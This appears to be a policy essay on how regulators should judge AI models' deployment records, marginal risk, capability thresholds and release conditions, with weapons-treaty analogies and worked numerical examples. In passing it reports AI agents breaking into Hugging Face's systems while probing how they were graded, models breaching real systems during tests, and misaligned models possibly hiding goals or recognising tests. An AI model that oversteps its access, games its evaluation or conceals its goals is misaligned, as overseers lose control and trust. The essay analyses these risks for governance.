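| Incidents expected by now from a dangerous model | Share that people notice | Chance that a dangerous model has a clean record | Probability that this model is dangerous |
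|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All | 99% | 49.75% |
| 10 | All | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| 10 | One in ten | 37% | 27% |

In the first row, a dangerous model would almost certainly have a clean record too, so the regulator has learned practically nothing. In the second row, people would very probably have noticed an incident if the model were dangerous, so the regulator can be confident that it is safe. The third row has the same number of incidents as the second, but people notice only a tenth of them, so λ falls from 10 to 1. This makes the estimated danger about 6,000 times higher than with perfect detection.

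The formula does not include the number of sessions, so a product with a hundred million users may still belong in the first row if no capable attacker has tried to misuse it. Producing the 10 incidents in the other rows would take about 100 serious attempts, each with a one in ten chance of success.

The initial 50 percent is arbitrary, but a regulator who started at 1 percent and had a record like the one in the first row would still be at about 1 percent afterwards. When a record is this uninformative, the estimate has to be based on something else, such as a capability evaluation.

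The absence of a known attack with mail-order DNA is only modestly reassuring, because very few people have both the skill and the wish to make a dangerous virus. We would expect few attempts even if screening worked badly. A clean record is stronger evidence when capable attackers have tried and someone would have noticed if they had succeeded. A company that cites a clean record should therefore publish how many serious attempts it has detected. It should also run simulated attacks without telling its monitoring staff, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it detects most attacks or only a tenth of them.

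### When an old record stops applying

AI companies often put a new model into an existing product without changing the product's name. Customers may think of it as the same assistant they have used for years, although most of its record belongs to weaker models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, explains that its models had been safe to deploy until then because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. A record that is clean for this reason gives no assurance about a model that is capable enough to pose those risks.

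Less than 17 months later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so the deployment records of those models are weak evidence of what attackers could do with Astra.

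In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) was careful about applying evidence from one model to others. Its argument relied mainly on evidence about Claude Opus 4, and it set conditions that a later model had to meet to be covered. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic also left out most of the evidence it had gathered after releasing Opus 4, so that the argument would be easier to apply to similar models.

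New tools can make a model's record out of date even if the model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a test with the tools available today and pass it with tools released later. Users also find better ways to prompt a model after its release, and an attacker can combine two models with different strengths. For reasons like these, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

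New users can have a similar effect. A few vetted partners may use a model without incident because they are trustworthy, so their record is weak evidence of what will happen when anyone can sign up. Hobby drones had the same problem when ready-to-fly versions reached people outside the clubs. Under OpenAI's framework, some of these changes call for a new assessment when the existing reports no longer apply, such as letting customers train a model further or releasing its weights.

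Finally, a record may look clean because nobody saw the failures. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers. This led it to revise an earlier assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The absence of alarms during those months was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, although the gap does not show that anyone misused a model.

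That summer OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models also breaching real systems during tests. Anthropic's record had therefore looked better than it was until OpenAI's disclosure.

### Earlier models in company policies

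AI companies most often use earlier deployments to decide how thoroughly to test a new model. A new model that scores below one already judged safe may need little further testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a new model may also need little further testing if it is about as capable as a model that was safe with safeguards and will have the same safeguards. The comparison relies mostly on automated tests and can take only a few days. A closer examination of a model near a threshold for dangerous capabilities may take a couple of weeks or more.

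This is a sensible way to save effort, because most new models are not the most capable. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, a compressed or further trained version of a model that was below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability. Compressing a model usually makes it cheaper to run without teaching it anything new.

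Small improvements add up. Suppose a company fully analyses a model only if it is at least 20 percent more capable than an earlier one, and each new release is 5 percent more capable than the last. If the company always compares a model with its immediate predecessor, it will never need to do a full analysis. If it compares each model with the last one it fully analysed, the fourth release after that one will need a full analysis, because it will be about 22 percent more capable (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

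Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, comes closer to the better method. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. It also reports on the risks of all its publicly available models every three to six months, which should catch a gradual increase. But the company decides what counts as significant. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small gains on a test become harder to interpret as a model approaches a dangerous threshold, so a smaller difference ought to trigger a new analysis at that point.

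Anthropic also uses its experience with earlier models as direct evidence of safety. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four arguments that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned (pursuing harmful goals its developers did not intend) without the company knowing. One of these arguments is based on previous Anthropic models. Anthropic also included experience with earlier models among its arguments in February.

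The record of previous models is relevant because Anthropic trained them in similar ways. But a misaligned model that hid its goals well could have produced the same clean record. The August report acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Experience with earlier models can support the other arguments but shouldn't replace any of them.

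In its framework, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but says that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards against harms that "have never been realized". OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, though it still applied the framework to Astra the following month. The new version should keep the distinction between existing and new risks.

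### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Companies also look at what their rivals have released. If a rival releases a dangerous capability with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its own requirements. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

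Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Its current policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest version in December, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

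Anthropic may now justify a decision partly by marginal risk, meaning how much its models add to the total risk. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small.

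These conditions make the argument harder to abuse, but companies still judge for themselves whether they have met the conditions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Marginal risk also appears in the scale that Anthropic proposed after the June dispute over Fable 5, for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic suggests scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

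- "capability gain", or how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

A jailbreak scores low for capability gain if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can achieve the same thing. This helps a security team focus on what would help an attacker. But the score can fall as rival models improve. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness. The other criteria do not depend on rivals in this way. A widely known technique even scores higher for discoverability, so publishing the four scores separately would give a fuller picture than combining them into a single number.

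A moving baseline can let a large risk build up through increases that are each acceptable. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI, and that companies may release a model if it raises the success rate by no more than 5 percentage points.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous model | Increase over having no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
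| First | 6% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 10% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 14% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 4 points | 16 points |

Each of the four models is acceptable when compared with its predecessor, but a novice using the fourth is nine times as likely to succeed as a novice with no AI. The second model would already have exceeded the limit if it had been compared with having no AI. Different companies could release the four models without any company breaking its own rules.

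A benign deployment history makes it more likely that a new model will be judged against the previous one. If the first model has been on sale for a year without a known attack, it seems a natural reference point for the second, even though one such year may provide very little evidence about a rare danger. The second model then becomes the reference point for the third.

The companies avoid this problem in some of their capability thresholds by using a fixed baseline, so later releases cannot make a model look less capable. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

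However, OpenAI can still consider rivals when it decides what safeguards such a model needs. Under its framework, its safety advisers should take into account the "baseline risk from other deployments". A model could therefore still count as dangerous but require weaker safeguards than before. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival limits this decline, but the least careful developer can still influence everyone else's standards.

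### When withholding a capability protects no one

The best defence of marginal risk is that withholding something freely available protects nobody and inconveniences honest customers. This argument helped to justify relaxing export controls on encryption, and Anthropic made it about Fable 5. A baseline fixed in 2021 would eventually require strong safeguards on abilities that every attacker already had.

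The argument is sound when the substitute gives the same help to the same people with no more effort. An expert may be able to get similar results by combining a free model with several other tools, while a beginner would give up. In that case, a new product that does everything in one step adds a good deal of risk, even though the capability was technically available before.

Who makes the argument also matters. Suppose five companies sell models that give attackers the same help. Each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing, because attackers would switch to one of the other four. But withdrawing all five might achieve a lot. A government that accepted each company's argument would leave all five models on sale.

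Marginal risk is therefore a better argument when a company acts alone than when a regulator has authority over all its competitors. Anthropic largely accepts this in its policy, which describes the situation as a collective action problem and suggests that third parties should judge the safety arguments of all the relevant leading developers. A regulator should measure each model against a fixed baseline as well as against current alternatives. If a model is much more dangerous than the fixed baseline but barely more dangerous than current alternatives, the regulator should consider tightening the rules for every model at that level.

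A regulator can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and it may have no authority over foreign suppliers. If such a model is a true substitute for a domestic product, restricting the domestic product adds nothing, and it is better to strengthen defences, for example by repairing vulnerable software or screening DNA orders. The decision to release the weights of a highly capable model is therefore especially important, because it permanently changes what everyone else can describe as freely available.

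Companies have sometimes held back new models despite the competition. In August 2026 OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of one kind of training, and kept a significant part of its work on Astra paused until it could meet a tougher security standard. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Unless a rival already offers the same abilities, holding back an unreleased model can do more good than withdrawing an old one, because attackers do not yet have a substitute and other developers cannot yet cite it to justify their own releases.

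## Should evaluations and thresholds ignore intended use?

Even with a fixed baseline, regulators have to decide whether a product's purpose should affect how they test it. The maker of a coding agent for accountants might reasonably ask why its product needs the same tests as a security tool. The answer depends on whether officials are choosing what to examine or deciding what to allow, and people often treat these as one decision.

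### Why a stated purpose is a poor guide

The company that makes a product writes its statement of purpose and may gain from the wording. Both the EU's AI Act and the US chip rules treat some products more leniently because of how a company describes them. A company whose product has two markets can benefit without lying by describing the less regulated one.

A stated purpose doesn't bind customers either, as the extortionist and the spies who misused Claude Code in 2025 showed.

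A model's purpose can also change after release without retraining. A bank might buy a writing assistant, connect it to its document store, and later let it run commands on the bank's computers, each for a good reason. But testers who had evaluated only its writing would have skipped the tasks that now matter most.

Finally, tests that ignore purpose produce results that officials can compare. If testers choose tasks to fit the product, a tutoring program gets algebra problems and a security tool gets networks to break into, even when both run on the same model. Common tasks also let officials set a threshold before they know whose product will cross it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make a similar argument about limits on risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*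 (2024), noting that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable.

### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that nearly every strong general-purpose model would cross a threshold that ignored intended use. Other developers want the same general gains that made Mythos Preview good at attacking software. Koessler and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection, the argument that AI models, like electricity, have so many uses that a developer cannot foresee the consequences, let alone take responsibility for all of them.

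Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem, because merely contributing to a harm is not enough to make someone liable. Regulators can likewise specify which effects count. They might concentrate on single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company built the final product and could be held accountable. A threshold that caught every strong model would be absurd if crossing it led to a ban, but if it leads to a closer look, officials can learn from a growing number of crossings that a dangerous ability is becoming common.

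Another objection is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until it fails, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download these tools, defenders benefited greatly from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

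But measuring an ability doesn't take it away from defenders. A high score can even be the reason to give them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The harder problem is deciding who counts as a defender. A programme for companies that maintain critical software does little directly for the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan consider badly defended.

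Risk depends not only on a model's capability but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that ignore likelihood can set thresholds that are too strict. This is a good reason not to base a release decision on a test score alone, but a weaker reason not to start with the score. A model that gives attackers no help adds no risk of misuse, however many of them use it, so it makes sense to measure the help first and estimate the other factors afterwards.

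The remaining objection is that restrictions aimed at a few criminals also burden harmless users. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, issued after they wrote this, had all three.

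However, a test burdens users with little beyond some delay. The larger burdens come from what officials do with the result. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves place voluntary evaluations before release fairly low on their scale, and say such evaluations could give defenders more time if done well. Their objection is therefore a reason to avoid automatic restrictions, but not measurement.

### How the weapons treaties use purpose

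The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, calls this the "general purpose criterion". According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone makes, keeps or uses it for a purpose the treaty permits, and its type and quantity suit that purpose.

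The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives two reasons for this approach. The first is that most toxic chemicals could have both peaceful and hostile uses. Industry uses chlorine to make many ordinary products, so banning it would be absurd, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. The second is that the treaty had to cover chemicals that nobody had yet developed. A fixed list would also have encouraged weapons programmes to invent something not on it.

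The Biological Weapons Convention takes a similar approach. It bans agents and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. A laboratory may keep a small sample of a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify a tonne. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, therefore notes that the ban on agents is not absolute.

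The chemical treaty adds three lists of substances, called schedules. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* explains that these identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The criteria for the first schedule include past use as a weapon, a structure similar to a chemical already on it, and little or no permitted use. The third schedule covers dangerous chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities.

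A factory therefore faces inspection because of what it makes, even if nobody suspects it of making weapons. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty, adds that verification also covers plants producing certain organic chemicals that appear on none of the lists. This makes sense because someone could repurpose an existing chemical plant, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes. Even if the owner is honest about what the plant is for, somebody else could make something different there.

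The lists take some account of purpose. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War. Despite that history, it is on the third schedule, which has the lightest inspections, because industry needs so much of it. Chlorine, which was also used as a weapon in that war and is widely used in industry, is not on any of the lists.

The biological treaty has a purpose test but no comparable inspections. A government can describe its work as protective, and other countries have no routine way to check.

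The treaties show why officials should separate judging conduct from choosing what to examine. Purpose is essential to judging conduct, since breaking into a company's network is a crime unless the company requested it as a service. But purpose can mislead officials who are choosing what to examine, because people with something to hide will claim an innocent purpose, and honest people may not know what their work makes possible. The 2017 American framework for pathogen research mistakenly exempted work from special review because of its medical purpose.

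### A two-stage test for a coding agent

If a company wants to sell a coding agent to small shops for maintaining their websites, officials could decide in two stages. They would first measure what the agent can do, regardless of its intended use, and then consider that use and everything else they know to decide how the company may release it.

In the first stage, outside testers get a version of the agent that does not refuse dangerous requests, but they get no marketing material. They give the agent hacking tools, plenty of tokens and repeated attempts. If customers will be able to train the model further, the testers also train it further. They ask it to find unknown flaws in real software, turn a flaw into a working attack, and take over a simulated company network with active defenders.

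Officials have announced in advance that an agent crosses the threshold if it can take over the network more than 5 percent of the time. By the rule of three, 20 failures in a row would show only that the success rate is probably below 15 percent, so testers need about 60 failures in a row to conclude that it is below 5 percent. This agent succeeds in 9 of 60 attempts, or 15 percent, which is too many to attribute to chance. If it had stayed below the threshold on this task and the others, the company could have sold it with ordinary precautions.

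In the second stage, reviewers consider purpose, users, safeguards and track record. They can reach different decisions about the same agent depending on how the company wants to release it.

| Proposed release | What reviewers would consider | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| To any small shop | Shops rarely need to write attacks; skilled testers could not get past the safeguards | Release with attack-writing blocked |
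| To vetted security firms | Their work requires attacks; the company knows who they are and can monitor them | Release with fewer blocks |
| As weights for anyone to download | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Delay until defenders have prepared, unless equivalent models are already free |

Intended use should count only to the extent that something enforces it, and stating it in an advertisement does not enforce it. The company could confine the agent to websites that customers have proved they control, and block abilities that shops do not need. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern when it released one model in two forms.

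The chemical treaty requires the type and quantity of a chemical to suit the stated purpose, and a similar rule for software could also be used to check customers after release. A security firm that says it is testing one client's network should not be probing the networks of 200 strangers. The company can compare what customers do with what they said they would do, without guessing their intentions from the wording of each request.

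The agent's record also belongs in the second stage. If skilled attackers spend a year trying to misuse the agent, and the company detects them and none succeeds, the company has a good argument for relaxing some of the blocks. The record should not change the first-stage score, because the agent is still just as capable.

Officials should require a new capability test if:

- further training or new tools make the agent noticeably more capable than the version they last tested in full;
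- the company plans to let customers train the model or to publish its weights;
- users get much better results from it than the testers did;
- six months have passed since the last one.

If the company decides to sell the agent to everyone instead of only to security firms, reviewers have to reconsider the release, but they can reuse the old test result. The same is true when someone finds a way around a safeguard, unless the bypass reveals an ability the testers missed.

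### Where the design would fail

Thorough testing is expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt. With that budget, the 60 attempts at one task would use 6 billion tokens and cost $60,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million, excluding the testers' pay. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but a university group might have to abandon its model.

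Small developers could do less testing by relying on other people's tests. A company that builds a product on a tested model would need a new test only if it added training or tools that might make the model more dangerous. Regulators could also start with cheap automated tests and reserve the full version for models that score high. Using training compute to choose which models to screen would miss some dangerous small models, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that it could also leave evaluators with too many large, harmless ones to test.

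Secrecy is harder to deal with. The US government's cyber benchmarks, for example, are classified. Officials could publish the threshold and the method, keep the tasks secret, and ask another country's institute to repeat some of the tests. The second stage would still require information that no single organisation has. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about likely attackers and society's weak points. Both companies and governments have reasons not to share this information.

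When a model's weights are open, most of the second stage disappears, so the decision has to rest almost entirely on the capability score. Foreign developers may ignore the result.

The tests can also be dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were trying to find out how they were being graded. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and admit that their own earlier work paid too little attention to harm during development and testing. Rules about release do not prevent such incidents, and the first stage deliberately gives hacking tools to a capable agent that does not refuse requests. Testers should therefore have to show that they can contain an agent before they receive it.

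### Limits on risk instead of capability

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI risk threshold would automatically account for users and safeguards, which the two-stage design leaves until later. It could also make limits for different dangers equally strict by expressing them in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

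Suppose officials decide that the shops' coding agent may add no more than 0.05 major hospital outages a year, or one every 20 years. They estimate that a public version would lead 200 criminals a year to attempt an attack they would not otherwise have made, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an outage. The added risk is

200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 outages a year,

which is four times the limit. If identity checks kept out nine in ten of these criminals, the figure would fall to 0.02, and the company could sell the agent to vetted customers. The agent's capability is the same in both cases.

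Nobody knows whether 200 is the right number of criminals. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, the estimate ranges from 0.02 to 2 outages a year for the public version and from 0.002 to 0.2 for the vetted version. The limit falls inside both ranges, so the calculation cannot show whether either version exceeds it. A company could get the answer it wanted by choosing a convenient number of criminals.

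Koessler and colleagues consider this unreliability the main weakness of risk thresholds. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The paper cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then relying on the capability thresholds for most decisions. In the hospital example, officials would work backwards from the risk limit. With 200 criminals, each could have at most a 0.05/200, or 1 in 4,000, chance of success. Officials would then ask specialists what test score would indicate that the model could help a criminal that much. The answer would be rough, but officials would have to explain why they had chosen 5 percent for the network test rather than 1 or 20 percent.

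This fits the two-stage design well. Rough estimates of risk can help officials set the threshold and compare ways of releasing a model. Officials should not use them to exempt a model from testing, because testing replaces some of the guesses with measurements.

### Defences instead of limits

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should rely much less on restricting models and much more on resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They already called resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

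Their argument starts from how quickly AI spreads. AI needs no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps what researchers could publish. A cheaper way of training models could still make these restrictions ineffective. Better defences, by contrast, help no matter where an attack comes from.

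They want governments to pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products, and improve the screening of DNA orders. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. A coding agent that refuses to attack a hospital avoids the harmful use. The hospital's own security defends against an attack, and its backups help repair the damage equally well whichever agent the attacker used.

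Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect this work because it requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to cooperate for years. A government can restrict an AI company much more quickly, and putting the burden on the company that created the risk is morally satisfying.

This is a strong argument against relying on permanent limits, but a less convincing one against short delays. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner also has doubts about keeping dangerous capabilities scarce, but she sees value in the time before they spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". A new capability may at first require one of the world's best computing clusters, but it can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She supports limited efforts to lengthen that period, along with better forecasts of which dangerous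 capabilities are coming.

Capability tests can provide those forecasts. If the shops' agent can take over a defended network today, hospitals should expect criminals with a free model to be able to do the same soon. Tests that ignore purpose are particularly useful because the warning might come from a product nobody had thought of as a weapon.

Resilience has its own weaknesses. Toner acknowledges the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody has to pay for it, and hospitals and taxpayers are no more responsible for cyberattacks than those companies are. The history of fuzzers is also less reassuring than it seems, because fuzzers found crashes but a person still had to turn them into working attacks, whereas Mythos Preview could do both.

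Kapoor and Narayanan have since become more worried about this danger. In September 2026 they wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and that AI agents could plausibly upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence and expected highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, governments should spend much more on defences and will need capability tests to decide which to build first.

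### Counting defensive uses

Nobody has a good way to decide how much a model's defensive uses should count in its favour. A company can report how many flaws its agent found, but that number alone does not show whether people are safer.

In an invented example, a set of programs contains 1,000 serious flaws, and criminals would exploit 20 of them without the agent. The company releases the agent to everyone at once. Owners repair 700 flaws, and criminals exploit 30 of the remaining 300. The company can truthfully say that it helped to fix 700 flaws, even though the number of exploited flaws has risen by half.

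If defenders get the agent a few months earlier and repair 900 flaws, criminals exploit only 10. At the same rate of exploitation, defenders must repair more than 800 flaws for the agent to do more good than harm. Whether they can depends on how quickly owners install repairs, which a test of the agent cannot measure.

Even these figures give every flaw equal weight, though ten attacks on hospitals would be worse than 30 on small online shops. Attacks prevented by repairing a flaw are also hard to count, while successful attacks are more likely to become known. A regulator who counts only documented cases may therefore undervalue defence, but a company's estimate of the attacks it prevented may be too high.

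Other industries have tried to put harm and benefit on one scale. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit to society should justify the risk of one death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation and used company revenue to estimate the benefit. This method would work badly for AI because revenue misses much of the value of scientific discoveries, and a free tool that protected thousands of clinics would be counted as having no benefit.

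Until someone finds a better method, reviewers should keep defensive benefits out of the capability score and weigh them when deciding whether to release the agent. They can ask who will get the agent first, whether that group includes hospitals and schools, and how long its members usually take to fix a flaw.
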